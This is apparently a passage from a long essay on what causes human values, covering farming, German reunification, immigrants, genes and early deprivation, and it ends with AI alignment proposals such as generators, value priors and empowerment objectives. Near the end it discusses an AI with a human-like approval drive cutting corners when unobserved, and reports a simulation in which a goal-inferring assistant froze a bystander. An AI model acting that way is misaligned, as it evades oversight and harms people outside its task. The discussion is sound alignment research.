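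In the third task, the farmers chose which two of three pictures belonged together. A rabbit, for example, could be paired with a carrot by relationship or with a cat by category. The rice farmers paired by relationship more often, but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for traits such as age and the mother's education.

To save water, about a third of the farmers on the rice farm grow other crops each year. Those who were not growing rice at the time gave much the same answers as those who were, so the farm's effect on people does not depend on what they are growing that year. Shared habits and expectations are a more likely explanation. Here, a material condition seems to have created a culture that now affects people directly.

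The effects were small for individuals. The correlation between farm and answers was about 0.18 for the family circles and for loyalty, so the farm accounts for roughly 3% (0.18²) of the variation between farmers. An effect this small could still matter a great deal for differences between regions of many millions of people. The study also compared only two farms, so any other difference between them, such as an influential manager in the 1960s, could have produced the same pattern. Testing more farmers on each farm would not rule this out. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance and could not sample the farmers at random. Finally, how people sort pictures or draw circles is only indirect evidence of what they care about, though their choice between a friend and a stranger is more direct evidence.

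### East and West Germans

Germany provides a larger experiment. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a household survey that asked people directly who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people who need care. In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say this was mainly the state's job.

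Average incomes in East and West Germany had been almost identical before the Second World War, and the Allies drew the border without asking Germans what kind of state they preferred. Experience of communism is therefore a likely cause. Age differences support this, since the gap was between 21 and 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, but between 3 and 11 points among those born after 1975, who lived under communism only as children and young teenagers.

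Self-interest explains part of the gap. The East was poorer, so its people had more to gain from government spending. Accounting for the money each German state received from other states and the federal government shrank the gap by about a quarter on average. This is a rare estimate of how much present material conditions contribute to a difference in values, although the East's poverty was partly a result of communism.

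Migration could explain part of the gap between East and West. About 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a powerful state may have been the most eager to go. But migration alone would not explain why many of the people who stayed changed their views after reunification. Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed two-thirds of this to people changing their minds and the rest to younger people replacing older ones. They calculated that the gap would close within 20 to 40 years of reunification if it kept shrinking at the same speed.

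The convergence between East and West Germans slowed after 2002. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more, and people who had also answered in earlier years had hardly moved closer together. At this slower pace, views on support for the sick would take another 98 years to converge. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is a reliable forecast, but the slowdown is a good reason not to assume that values adjust steadily to new conditions.

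The 2017 survey also included people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families than those whose parents came from the West. The evidence for a similar difference was weaker for state support of the old, and the differences for the other three groups could easily be due to chance. Being born in the East made no clear difference once the researchers took the parents' origin into account. Communism could not have shaped these young people's views directly, but their parents could have passed on what they had learned under it.

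### The children of immigrants

Immigrants' children grow up under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbours, but often with a different culture at home. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) studied married American women aged 30 to 40 in 1970 whose fathers had come from abroad. They measured the culture of each father's country by how many women worked there in 1950 and how many children women had. Women whose fathers came from countries with larger families had more children themselves, about 0.4 more for each standard deviation in family size across countries. Women whose fathers came from countries where more women worked also worked more. The wages and laws that mothers and grandmothers had faced in those countries could not directly affect these women in America.

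Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal (2011) compared immigrants' views on redistribution in 32 mostly European countries with the average view in the immigrants' birth countries. Immigrants from places where people favour redistribution favoured it more, and the effect was as large as that of household income. The effect remained strong in the second generation.

Children inherit genes as well as customs from their parents, so these studies alone cannot exclude a genetic explanation. But there is little reason to expect large genetic differences between East and West Germans, or between the people whom the Chinese government sent to the two farms. Genes could explain the whole pattern only if a separate accident of selection had occurred in each case. Culture and experience are the simpler explanation, though they need not be the only one.

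### Changes in values since 1981

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries moved apart on 27 of 40 questions about values between 1981 and 2022. If material conditions determined values, countries should instead become more alike as they grow richer and adopt the same technology. The study used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured divergence on each question by the standard deviation of the countries' average answers.

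Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The standard deviation rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. In the first Australian survey, 39% of people listed obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32% in the first Pakistani survey. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Forty years is far too short for genetic change to explain these shifts.

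Wealth was still the best predictor of which countries had similar values, but its effect varied between countries. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Neighbouring countries also became more alike in their values relative to distant ones. This fits Millidge's suggestion that people rely more on their culture when their basic needs are met, but different laws, religions or governments could produce the same result.

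The divergence may also be temporary. Suppose that ten countries all start with an average of 0.1 on some question and all end at 0.9, but five change 40 years before the others. The standard deviation across countries is 0 at the start, 0.4 in the middle and 0 again at the end, so values would appear to diverge if we saw only the first half. Jackson and Medvedev found that the divergence slowed in the later surveys. We would expect this near the middle of such a process, but also if countries had settled into lasting differences, so we can't yet tell from the data which is happening.

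### When culture changes genes

Over thousands of years, culture can change a population's genes. Most mammals, and many people, lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. When some human groups began to keep dairy animals, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genetic variants responsible became common among their descendants. Researchers call this gene-culture coevolution because the custom changes which genes spread, and those genes then make the custom more useful.

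A simple model shows how long it takes. If carriers of a variant leave a fraction s more descendants than others, then after t generations

odds(t) = odds(0) · (1 + s)^t

where the odds are the number of copies of the variant divided by the number of copies of the alternative. With an advantage of 5% and a starting frequency of 1%, the variant needs about 94 generations to reach 50%. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 2,350 years. In the 70 years or so since the founding of the farms in Ningxia, it would have risen from 1% to less than 1.2%. This is why we can mostly ignore genetic change when we explain the values of East Germans, but not when we explain the values that humans have acquired over their whole history.

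The same process could have affected motives. If a community punishes rule-breakers for thousands of years, people who feel shame easily may have more surviving children. Shame would then be an innate drive that exists partly because of culture. In the formula V = F(G, E, C, chance), G and C are separate inputs for a person at birth, but that person's G already carries effects of their ancestors' C. A list of generators taken from the genome would therefore include some effects of past culture without identifying them as cultural.

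The evidence for values is much weaker than the evidence for milk. Joan Chiao and Katherine Blizinsky (2010) found that a variant of a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, was more common in more collectivist countries. But neighbouring countries share ancestors, religions and ways of farming, which means many genes will correlate with many customs even if neither affects the other. *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture* (2021) examines the question within China using scores that add up many small genetic associations with a trait. Talhelm and Dong note that people in rice and wheat regions do differ genetically. Their own results show that a difference in loyalty can appear without any such genetic difference, though this does not rule out a genetic contribution to the larger gap between the regions.

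### Children who miss a normal upbringing

All the people in these studies grew up with somebody to care for them. In Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, many thousands of children lived in institutions where a few staff fed and washed them but had little time to talk to them or hold them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began after his fall, followed 136 such children aged 6 to 31 months. The researchers placed a randomly chosen half with foster families and left the rest in ordinary care. Because the choice was random, the placement very probably caused the later differences between the groups.

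At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 among the foster children, 73 among those in ordinary care, and 109 among local children who had never been in an institution. Foster care also helped children form close relationships. At three and a half, 49% of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with 18% of those in ordinary care and 65% of local children.

In a later follow-up by Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015), children who had been in institutions showed more callous and unemotional traits at about twelve, such as little guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Boys who had gone to foster families had fewer of these traits than boys who had not, but the researchers found no such benefit for girls. If the result for boys holds up, concern for others depends partly on early care.

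A separate study followed 165 Romanian children whom British families had adopted. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of those who had stayed longer still had difficulties as young adults, including trouble with attention and an unusual readiness to approach strangers. But about a fifth of this group never showed any of the problems the researchers measured.

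Monkeys show a similar dependence on early experience. Harry Harlow and colleagues found that females raised without mothers often ignored or attacked their first infants. These monkeys had missed very little that we would call culture. Even a drive as basic as caring for the young seems to need certain early experience to develop normally. An account of shared human values must therefore include such experience, although it will explain few differences between ordinary families because nearly all of them provide it.

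We can learn much less about the content of values from deprivation studies. The Romanian institutions deprived children of affection, conversation, play and individual attention all at once, so we cannot tell which of these caused a particular outcome. A child who rarely shares may lack concern for others, may not understand what others want, or may have learned that food disappears. The researchers measured intelligence, attachment and symptoms, and did not ask what the children thought about fairness, God or the duties of a host. The children were also still exposed to culture, since they heard Romanian and lived by the rules of an institution. To find out whether a child would come to value hospitality without being taught to, we would need children who had plenty of affection but never encountered the rule, and the only such children grow up in societies with other rules.

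## By what test should a cause be included or left out?

Nobody would come to value anything without genes, food, oxygen and other people, so a model that included every necessary cause would have to include nearly everything. Biologists have the same problem when they explain how an organism grows. They usually name its genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the organism needs both. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked what, apart from our own interests, could justify choosing some necessary causes over others. Farrell's *Causal selection in context* gives the example of a forest fire started by a dropped cigarette. Everyone blames the cigarette, although the fire needed oxygen just as much.

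### The case for treating causes alike

Developmental systems theory is a loose set of views about how organisms develop, whose best-known supporters are Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. As Stegmann (2012) explains in *Varieties of Parity*, they doubt that genes carry information for development, and they hold that organisms inherit much more than DNA. A child, for example, also inherits the contents of the egg, a womb and the language its parents speak. In 1994 Griffiths and Gray argued that the resources an organism inherits have many different roles but do not divide into two basic kinds, genes and everything else. Philosophers call this claim the parity thesis.

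Oyama supports it with parity-of-reasoning arguments. She holds that a reason good enough for genes is good enough for any other cause to which it applies. In *Evolution's Eye* she argues that biologists often favour genes for reasons that apply equally well to other causes. Their justification for the special status of genes then results from having already granted it.

The genome is in place before learning starts, and people share nearly all of it. This is the usual argument for calling the genetic part of development the generator of values, but it also applies to gravity and the womb. An adult who feeds and holds the baby is almost as universal. Anyone who includes genes but leaves these out needs a further reason.

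The weakest form of the parity thesis is only that development requires both genes and other things, which nobody disputes. A stronger form, which Stegmann calls Millean parity, is that all these factors belong to the same category of cause, even if their roles differ. Farrell notes that Oyama, Griffiths and Gray have also made the more modest claim that the split between genes and environment is only one way of sorting causes, helpful in some cases and unnecessary in others. On this modest view, genes can still be the best answer to particular questions.

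### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007) argued in *Causes that Make a Difference* that genes are not on a par with the factors around them. He started from the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changed X would change Y, at least over some range of values. The oxygen and the cigarette are both causes on this theory, and Waters calls such causes potential difference makers. An *actual* difference maker must also vary within a particular population, and its variation must account for some of the variation in the effect.

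His example is an experiment on the eye colour of fruit flies. Geneticists could have changed the colour by interfering with many parts of the cell, but only one relevant gene varied in the experimental population, and it fully explained the differences in colour. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* extends the point to other populations. DNA mutates readily, so it often explains differences in proteins. Transfer RNA, a molecule cells need to build proteins, hardly varies between cells or individuals, so it explains few of those differences.

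Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that a researcher who chooses a population has also partly chosen the cause. Every fly in the experiment had a protein needed for normal eye colour, so the protein explained none of the differences in eye colour, but it would have explained some if some flies had lacked it. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters on the ground that the population can be natural as well as laboratory-bred, but someone still has to choose it. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, imagine a neighbourhood of wooden houses with flammable paint, where space heaters account for every difference between the houses that burn and those that don't. A neighbourhood across the river has just as many heaters, but its houses are aluminium and never burn. An investigator who compared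 the two neighbourhoods would identify the wood as the cause.

Northcott's objection weakens the claim that the gene's special status depends on nature alone, but it makes Waters's test more useful for a theory of values. Choosing a population is much the same as choosing what to explain, so a researcher who asks why neighbours differ can leave out whatever culture they share.

Values that all humans share leave no variation between people to explain, so Waters's test cannot pick out any of their causes. We can still ask, as Woodward does, whether people in general would value something else if a given cause were different. Some of the evidence comes from other species, such as cats, which have a broken sweetness gene, and from unusual childhoods, such as those of the children in Romanian institutions.

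### How finely a cause controls its effect

Woodward also distinguishes causal relationships by their stability, meaning whether they continue to hold when background conditions change. A working sweetness receptor makes sugar pleasant in almost any childhood, while the genes of Alice, Byrnes's hypothetical authoritarian, would affect her politics only in a society where she came across authoritarian ideas.

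A cause is specific if it has many settings that produce correspondingly different effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific, unlike its power switch. Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive causes, which Calcott (2017) examines in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*. For example, they call a protein permissive when its presence triggers the formation of an entire body part.

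Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose to measure specificity in bits, as the mutual information between a cause and its effect:

I(X̂; Y) = Σ p(x̂) p(y|x̂) log₂ [p(y|x̂) / p(y)]

X is the cause, Y is the effect, and the sum runs over all their values. The hat means that somebody sets X by intervention instead of observing it. Empowerment is the same quantity, calculated with whichever probabilities for X give the highest result. To measure specificity, a researcher has to specify how likely each value of X is, and Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without those probabilities.

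For example, a stretch of DNA 300 letters long has 4³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If all are equally likely and each yields a different RNA molecule, the DNA carries 600 bits about the RNA. The enzyme that copies the DNA into RNA carries at most 1 bit if it can only be present or absent, and 0 bits in a population of cells that all have it. This is a strong argument that genes are special, but it concerns RNA, which cells copy directly from DNA.

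Values are many more causal steps from DNA than RNA is. Suppose a child could grow up with any one of 1,024 equally common customs, each of which would lead her to value something different. Her custom then carries 10 bits of information about what she values. If the thyroid fails in one person in a hundred, whether hers fails carries at most 0.08 bits, the entropy of a 1% chance. So if customs control the content of values this finely, the standard that makes DNA special in the production of RNA could make culture special in the production of values.

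Farrell finds that for traits far removed from DNA, biologists sometimes select genetic causes that are not specific, and sometimes specific causes that are not genetic. She thinks philosophers came to prize specificity partly because genetics was so successful that they drew many of their examples from it. High specificity is a good reason to include a cause, but a cause shouldn't be left out just because it lacks it. For example, any account of shared values must include the nervous system, even though its effect on them is not very specific, more like that of a power switch than a dial.

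### Two causes that work only in combination

Measuring one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose that half of a population inherits an outgoing temperament and half a reserved one. Independently of this, half live where hosts give large feasts and half where they receive one guest at a time. Here are two possible rules for who comes to cherish hospitality:

| Temperament | Custom | If only culture matters | If temperament must match custom |
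|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | Feasts | Yes | Yes |
| Outgoing | Single guests | No | No |
| Reserved | Feasts | Yes | No |
| Reserved | Single guests | No | Yes |

Under either rule, half the population cherishes hospitality, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any one person does. If only culture matters, setting the custom to feasts raises the probability that someone cherishes hospitality from ½ to 1, and log₂(1/½) = 1. Setting it to single guests raises the probability that they don't from ½ to 1, which also gives 1, so culture carries 1 bit. Changing someone's temperament leaves the probability at ½, and log₂(½/½) = 0, so genes carry 0 bits.

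If people cherish hospitality exactly when their temperament matches their culture's custom, half of the outgoing people may cherish it and so may half of the reserved ones. In that case, genes alone carry 0 bits of information about who cherishes hospitality, and culture alone also carries 0 bits, for the same reason. Together they carry 1 bit, because anyone who knows both can predict the answer with certainty. Whichever cause we count second seems to add the whole bit, and the bit cannot be divided into a genetic share and a cultural share.

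A twin researcher studying only the feasting people would find a heritability of 100%, because temperament determines everything there. A researcher studying the other people would find the same, but the genes associated with hospitality in one place would be associated with indifference to it in the other.

The result also changes with the population. If 90% of people live with feasts, an outgoing person has a 90% chance of cherishing hospitality and a reserved person a 10% chance. Genes alone then carry 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, while culture alone still carries 0. A researcher who tested the causes separately would keep genes and drop culture, even though growing up with the other custom would have reversed the outcome for anyone. So before leaving out a cause that carries no bits alone, a researcher has to test it in combination with the others.

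### Analysing variance and analysing causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a closely related argument about heritability in his 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only makes the mortar and his partner does all the laying, the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall cannot show how much each of them contributed. Geneticists avoid this problem by dividing up the *differences* between individuals instead, but Lewontin argues that they then answer a different question, often without noticing.

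He thinks they should study the norm of reaction, which lists the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. Suppose that children have one of two genotypes, A or B, and that we rate the danger of a childhood from 0 to 10. The importance they later attach to security is

A: 2 + 0.6 × danger

B: 5

Half the children have genotype A and half have genotype B. In both groups, childhood danger is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6. Children with A end up at 4.4, 5 or 5.6, while those with B always end up at 5. Both genotypes average 5, so an analysis of variance assigns genes no effect of their own. It attributes half of the small variance (0.12) to danger and half to the interaction between danger and genotype.

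Now suppose that a war raises the danger to 10 for every child. Those with A end up at 8 and those with B at 5. Genes then account for all the variance, and the total rises to 2.25, almost nineteen times what it was, even though every child has the same environment. Lewontin uses graphs of this kind to show that removing a source of variation can increase the total. The war changes the range of childhoods but not the norm of reaction.

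Real organisms can behave like this. Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept* describes an experiment in which researchers took three cuttings from each of seven plants and grew them at three elevations. The plant that grew tallest at sea level and high in the mountains was one of the shortest at the middle elevation. Lewontin cites similar data showing that the fruit-fly strain whose larvae survived best at one temperature was often not the best at another.

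Height is a real case like the imagined religious revival that twin studies would miss. Researchers have often put its heritability close to 90%, but Moore and Shenk report that South Koreans are nearly five inches taller on average than North Koreans, who have much the same genes but less to eat. A social cause can also look genetic. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the victims earn less. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success is heritable.

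Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the effects of genes and environment add up. Every genotype then responds to a change of environment by the same amount, so the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment and the analysis does reveal how the causes work. He thought researchers assumed far too readily that the effects add up, and he wanted them to stop estimating shares of variance in humans. Northcott agrees that the technique is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

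Abandoning this test would be an overreaction when the aim is to explain why individuals in one society differ now, since that question is about one population at one time. Lewontin's evidence for crossing lines also came from plants and insects, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many different environments. How often the lines cross for human values is unknown.

### Chance in the growth of a brain

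Animals with the same genes and nearly the same surroundings still turn out different. David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf (2017) showed this with Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning. They put newborn fish into separate, nearly identical tanks, and the fish still developed lasting differences in how active they were. Sean Buchanan and colleagues (2015) found that, within the same inbred strain of fruit flies, some individuals consistently preferred to turn left and others right. The offspring of flies with a strong preference did not inherit it.

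Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) traced another behavioural difference between flies to the brain. A group of visual neurons connects somewhat differently on the left and right sides, and the degree of asymmetry varies by chance from fly to fly. Flies with more asymmetry headed more directly towards an object. When the researchers produced asymmetry artificially, the flies' aim improved. Chance differences in wiring therefore pass Woodward's test, because changing the wiring changed the behaviour.

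Later experience can enlarge such differences. Julia Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 genetically identical mice in one large enclosure for three months. The mice increasingly differed in how widely they roamed, and those that roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Similarly, a child who happens to be slightly bolder than her identical twin may seek out different friends, who teach her to care about different things.

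None of these animals has values in the sense of things it would endorse on reflection, and a fly's aim is very different from a woman's sense of duty. Twin studies group developmental chance with measurement error and experiences the twins don't share, so we don't know how much chance contributes to human values, though the small size of the genome suggests that it contributes something.

Accidents of development explain little about whole societies because they average out. If they gave people's ratings of hospitality a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for a village of 400 would have a standard deviation of only 2/√400 = 0.1 points, and the average for a country of four million only 0.001. But accidents of history can affect everyone because people copy one another, as in the two villages that drifted towards opposite customs.

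### Reflection as a cause

The formula V = F(G, E, C, chance) has no separate term for a person's own reflection. She reflects with a brain she inherited, in a language she learned, about problems she has faced. Her reflection is therefore a product of the other causes, but it can also be a cause itself, just as her genes are causes even though they came from her parents. By Woodward's standard, reflection is a cause of her values if an intervention that changed how she reflected, but not her genes or upbringing, would have changed what she cared about.

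In the learning equation, what a person cares about now affects what she will care about next. In reflection, this happens without any new event in the outside world. For example, a woman who values both honesty and hospitality may realise that she flatters guests she dislikes. After comparing these two values, she may care less about one of them.

Gregory Maio and James Olson (1998) asked people to analyse their reasons for holding values such as equality, and then to rate the importance of those values again. Those who had analysed their reasons changed their ratings more than those who had not. Maio and Olson concluded that many people hold their values as truisms, which they have rarely had to defend. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of reflection, because the participants received no new arguments. However, a changed rating a few minutes later may show only that people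 were unsure how to answer.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) measured behaviour. They assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read a philosophical article and discussed it for 50 minutes, and some also watched a video. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. This is better evidence of a real change, but weaker evidence that reflection caused it, because the students had also heard what their classmates and teachers thought, and some may have conformed.

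A model that only predicts what people value today can leave reflection implicit, as part of F. A model meant to predict what they would value after more thought has to describe reflection explicitly, because two people with the same values now might revise them differently.

### The causes under each explanatory target

A model of the values all humans share should include a cause if changing it would change what people in general care about. A model of how people's values differ should include a cause if it varies in the population and helps to explain the differences there, alone or in combination with other causes.

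| Cause | Values all humans share | Differences between societies | Differences between individuals in one society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Include. Other drives or learning rules would give people other values. | Leave out for changes over a few decades, which are too fast for selection. Include over thousands of years. | Include. On most values, identical twins agree more than fraternal twins. |
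| Body | Include. Hunger, pain and a long childhood affect what everyone cares about. | Include where diet or disease differs greatly, though evidence about values is thin. | Include for illness, puberty and ageing, as with thyroid disorders. |
| Physical surroundings | Include the conditions that every child needs to develop normally. | Include. Farming rice or wheat seems to have led to different loyalties, probably by way of shared habits. | Usually leave out, because neighbours have much the same climate and food supply. |
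| Socialisation | Include. Children in institutions formed fewer secure attachments than children in foster families. | Include as the way children take on local rules, but not as the origin of the rules. | Include for religion and politics. Ordinary differences between homes seem to matter less for most other values. |
| Culture | Include the fact that people learn from one another, but no particular custom. | Include. East and West Germans still disagreed about the role of the state years after reunification. | Include where neighbours follow different customs, or where a custom changes what genes do. |
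| Chance in development | Leave out individual accidents, which average out. | Leave out for the same reason. Accidents of history count as part of culture. | Include. Animal experiments show that it affects behaviour, but its effect on human values is unmeasured. |
| Reflection | Include the capacity for it if the model covers what people endorse as well as what motivates them. | Include when one person's conclusions spread to others, after which they are part of culture. | Include. People who examine their reasons sometimes change their minds, though the evidence is limited. |

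## Is a short list of generators enough to align an AI?

Culture and upbringing help explain human values under every explanatory target, but engineers may not have to build them into an AI. In Wentworth's plan for alignment, researchers first find the generators, which he expects to be few because the genome is small. They then give an AI data like the data from which people form their values. If the AI has the right generators, it should be able to reconstruct those values, up to the ordinary variation between people.

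A short list would also be easier to check than a full description of human values. A commenter on Wentworth's talk pointed out that most programs that seem to sort lists correctly will fail on some unusual list, and that AIs that seem to share our values may fail in the same way. But people might understand a few simple generators well enough to trust them. The commenter liked the plan overall but would not bet their life on it.

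### The circle around the genes

Another commenter asked why Wentworth draws "such a clear and small circle around genes". Human babies who grew up on an alien world, cut off from civilisation, would have all our genes but perhaps few of our values. Stone Age people also had much the same genes as we do but different values. The commenter doubted that feeding an AI data would solve this, since AIs already have easy access to the human genome and to people of all ages. Even an AI that knew which genes matter might be unable to use them to raise virtual children in a useful way. It might leave out whatever made modern values differ from Stone Age ones, and it would need some way to choose between the values that different causes produce.

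Wentworth told the commenter who called many values cultural that culture counts as data from the environment, and that reply would apply here too. He expects that an AI with the hardwired part and typical data from a given culture could estimate values within the normal range for that culture.

This is a good answer to where culture enters the process, but somebody still has to choose the culture. Suppose engineers build two AIs with the same reward function r and learning rule L. They train one on records from a village where hosts feed every guest, and the other on records from a village where guests bring their own food. Both AIs would have human values by Wentworth's standard, yet they would disagree about whether a woman who serves her guests nothing has done wrong. Similarly, East and West Germans, who had similar genes but different experiences, disagreed about the role of the state.

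Combining the data still requires making the choice. For example, 90% of people in a country of 80 million might think that hosts must feed their guests, while 10% think so in a country of 20 million that produces 80% of the text.

| What counts equally | Support for the duty in the combined data |
|---|---|
| Each person | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Each country | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% |
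| Each page of text | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% |

All three figures are accurate. Even if the engineers had a complete account of how people in both countries came to hold their views, they would still not know which figure to use, because that is a question about fairness and authority.

Perhaps the engineers don't need to answer the question perfectly. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, rejects the objection that alignment is meaningless because humans have different goals. Given the choice, a large majority of people would prevent all life on Earth from dying, whatever else they disagreed about. Almost any normal person's values might be enough for an AI that only has to avoid such a catastrophe.

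Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, are less comfortable than Wentworth with ordinary human variation, since it includes sadists and sociopaths. They think the right values for an AI may depend on what it can do. An assistant that can affect only its owner may follow her preferences, but a system that can shape the whole future should not depend on any one person's whims. Wentworth's tolerance for variation therefore becomes harder to accept as the AI becomes more powerful.

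### Building in human drives, or using them as a first guess

Engineers could also use a list of generators to give an AI a human-like reward function. They might copy Byrnes's proposed drives for compassion and approval and let the AI learn the rest. This differs from asking an AI to reconstruct human values, because the AI would develop values of its own.

The same drives produce very different people, though. *Human Values Are Contingent* treats this variety as a bad sign for engineers, who want a method to give the same result every time. A copy of the human drive for approval might also lead an AI to cut corners when nobody is likely to find out. One participant in the debate about how AI values generalise argues that people usually keep to the rules but sometimes cut corners in this way, because evolution favoured those with a reputation as reliable partners. An AI could have many more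 chances to act unobserved.

A more modest use for the list is the one Sarma and Hay had in mind, as a first guess, or prior, for an AI that learns values by watching people. According to Bayes' rule,

P(value | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | value) × P(value)

Suppose a household robot sees a woman throw away a cake that fell on the floor before her guests arrived. She may care about their health, or she may just dislike broken cakes. If both explanations make her behaviour equally likely, the robot can't learn from it which is correct. But if the robot's list of drives initially made concern for others 20 times as likely as a dislike of broken cakes, the odds remain 20 to 1. Later the robot sees her serve a broken but clean cake. If this is eight times as likely when she cares about health, the odds rise to 160 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for a robot that started with even odds.

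The list doesn't have to be complete for this purpose, and it doesn't even have to consist of generators. Schwartz's ten values might serve as well as Panksepp's emotional systems. The main danger is too much confidence in the list. If the robot gives devotion to a football club a probability of zero because no drive on the list mentions it, no evidence, such as fans singing in a stadium, can raise that probability, because updating on evidence only multiplies it.

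Mistakes also matter more when the learner is capable. Dale and Saad point out that an AI that only imitates people cannot learn to outperform them, while one that infers their goals can pursue those goals with superhuman skill. If it infers a goal wrongly, it could pursue the mistaken goal just as skilfully.

### AI that gives people more options

Cannell would avoid most of this inference. He suggests that an AI should maximise *people's* empowerment, which he thinks would serve their long-term interests whatever they want. Human values are complicated and change over time, so errors in a model of them grow. But people with more control over their future can usually get more of whatever they come to value.

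Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to coding assistants, which suggest how a program might continue as somebody types. These assistants often write a long passage based on a wrong guess, and the user then has to repair it. The researchers trained their assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the user had a real decision to make. They took programs from a dataset and used a language model to find the longest continuation with

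P(continuation) > 2^(−η)

In their study of human users, η was 4, so the threshold was 1/16. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a 90% chance of coming next, the continuation can run to 26 tokens, because 0.9²⁶ is just above 1/16. If the next token has only a 5% chance, the continuation stops before that token.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version that could write at most 20 tokens at a time. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time and accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants may have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less. The study is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be useful without knowing what its user wants, but everyone worked on short programming problems, so it provides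 little evidence about an AI that could make major changes to someone's life.

An AI that gives one person more control may take control from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that helped only the user. The user and the bystander each tried to reach changing targets, and boxes could block their way. The researchers compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and pursued it. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts per row, the bystander had less control with each assistant than with one that acted at random.

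| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the top two rows could be due to chance, but those in the bottom two are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant had learned to expect a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to do this. In another case, a bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

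When the researchers instead rewarded the assistant for the combined empowerment of both people, the bystander gained control in 52% of the layouts where the original version had taken it away, with no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached fewer targets. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and acknowledge that there is no obviously correct way to choose the weights. Rewarding empowerment avoids the need to know what people want, but engineers still have to decide whose empowerment counts and by how much.

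Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could attain:

I = log₂ Σ C²

C is the chance of attaining a goal, reduced if it would take a long time, and the sum covers all possible goals. Two goals that the woman can certainly attain give her log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, so reliable options count for more. The chances come from a model of how people really behave, so a fortune that nobody could find adds almost nothing. This corrects a fault that Cannell acknowledged in the original formula.

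To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ controls how strongly the AI favours the less powerful. Take ξ = 1, and suppose the woman has 4 bits and her neighbour has 2. Then P is about 1.68. If the AI doubles the woman's attainable goals, she has 5 bits and P rises by 0.15. If it doubles the neighbour's, he has 3 bits and P rises by 0.74, nearly five times as much.

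Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They reason from simplified situations and leave practical tests to later work. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes algorithms for pursuing a similar measure.

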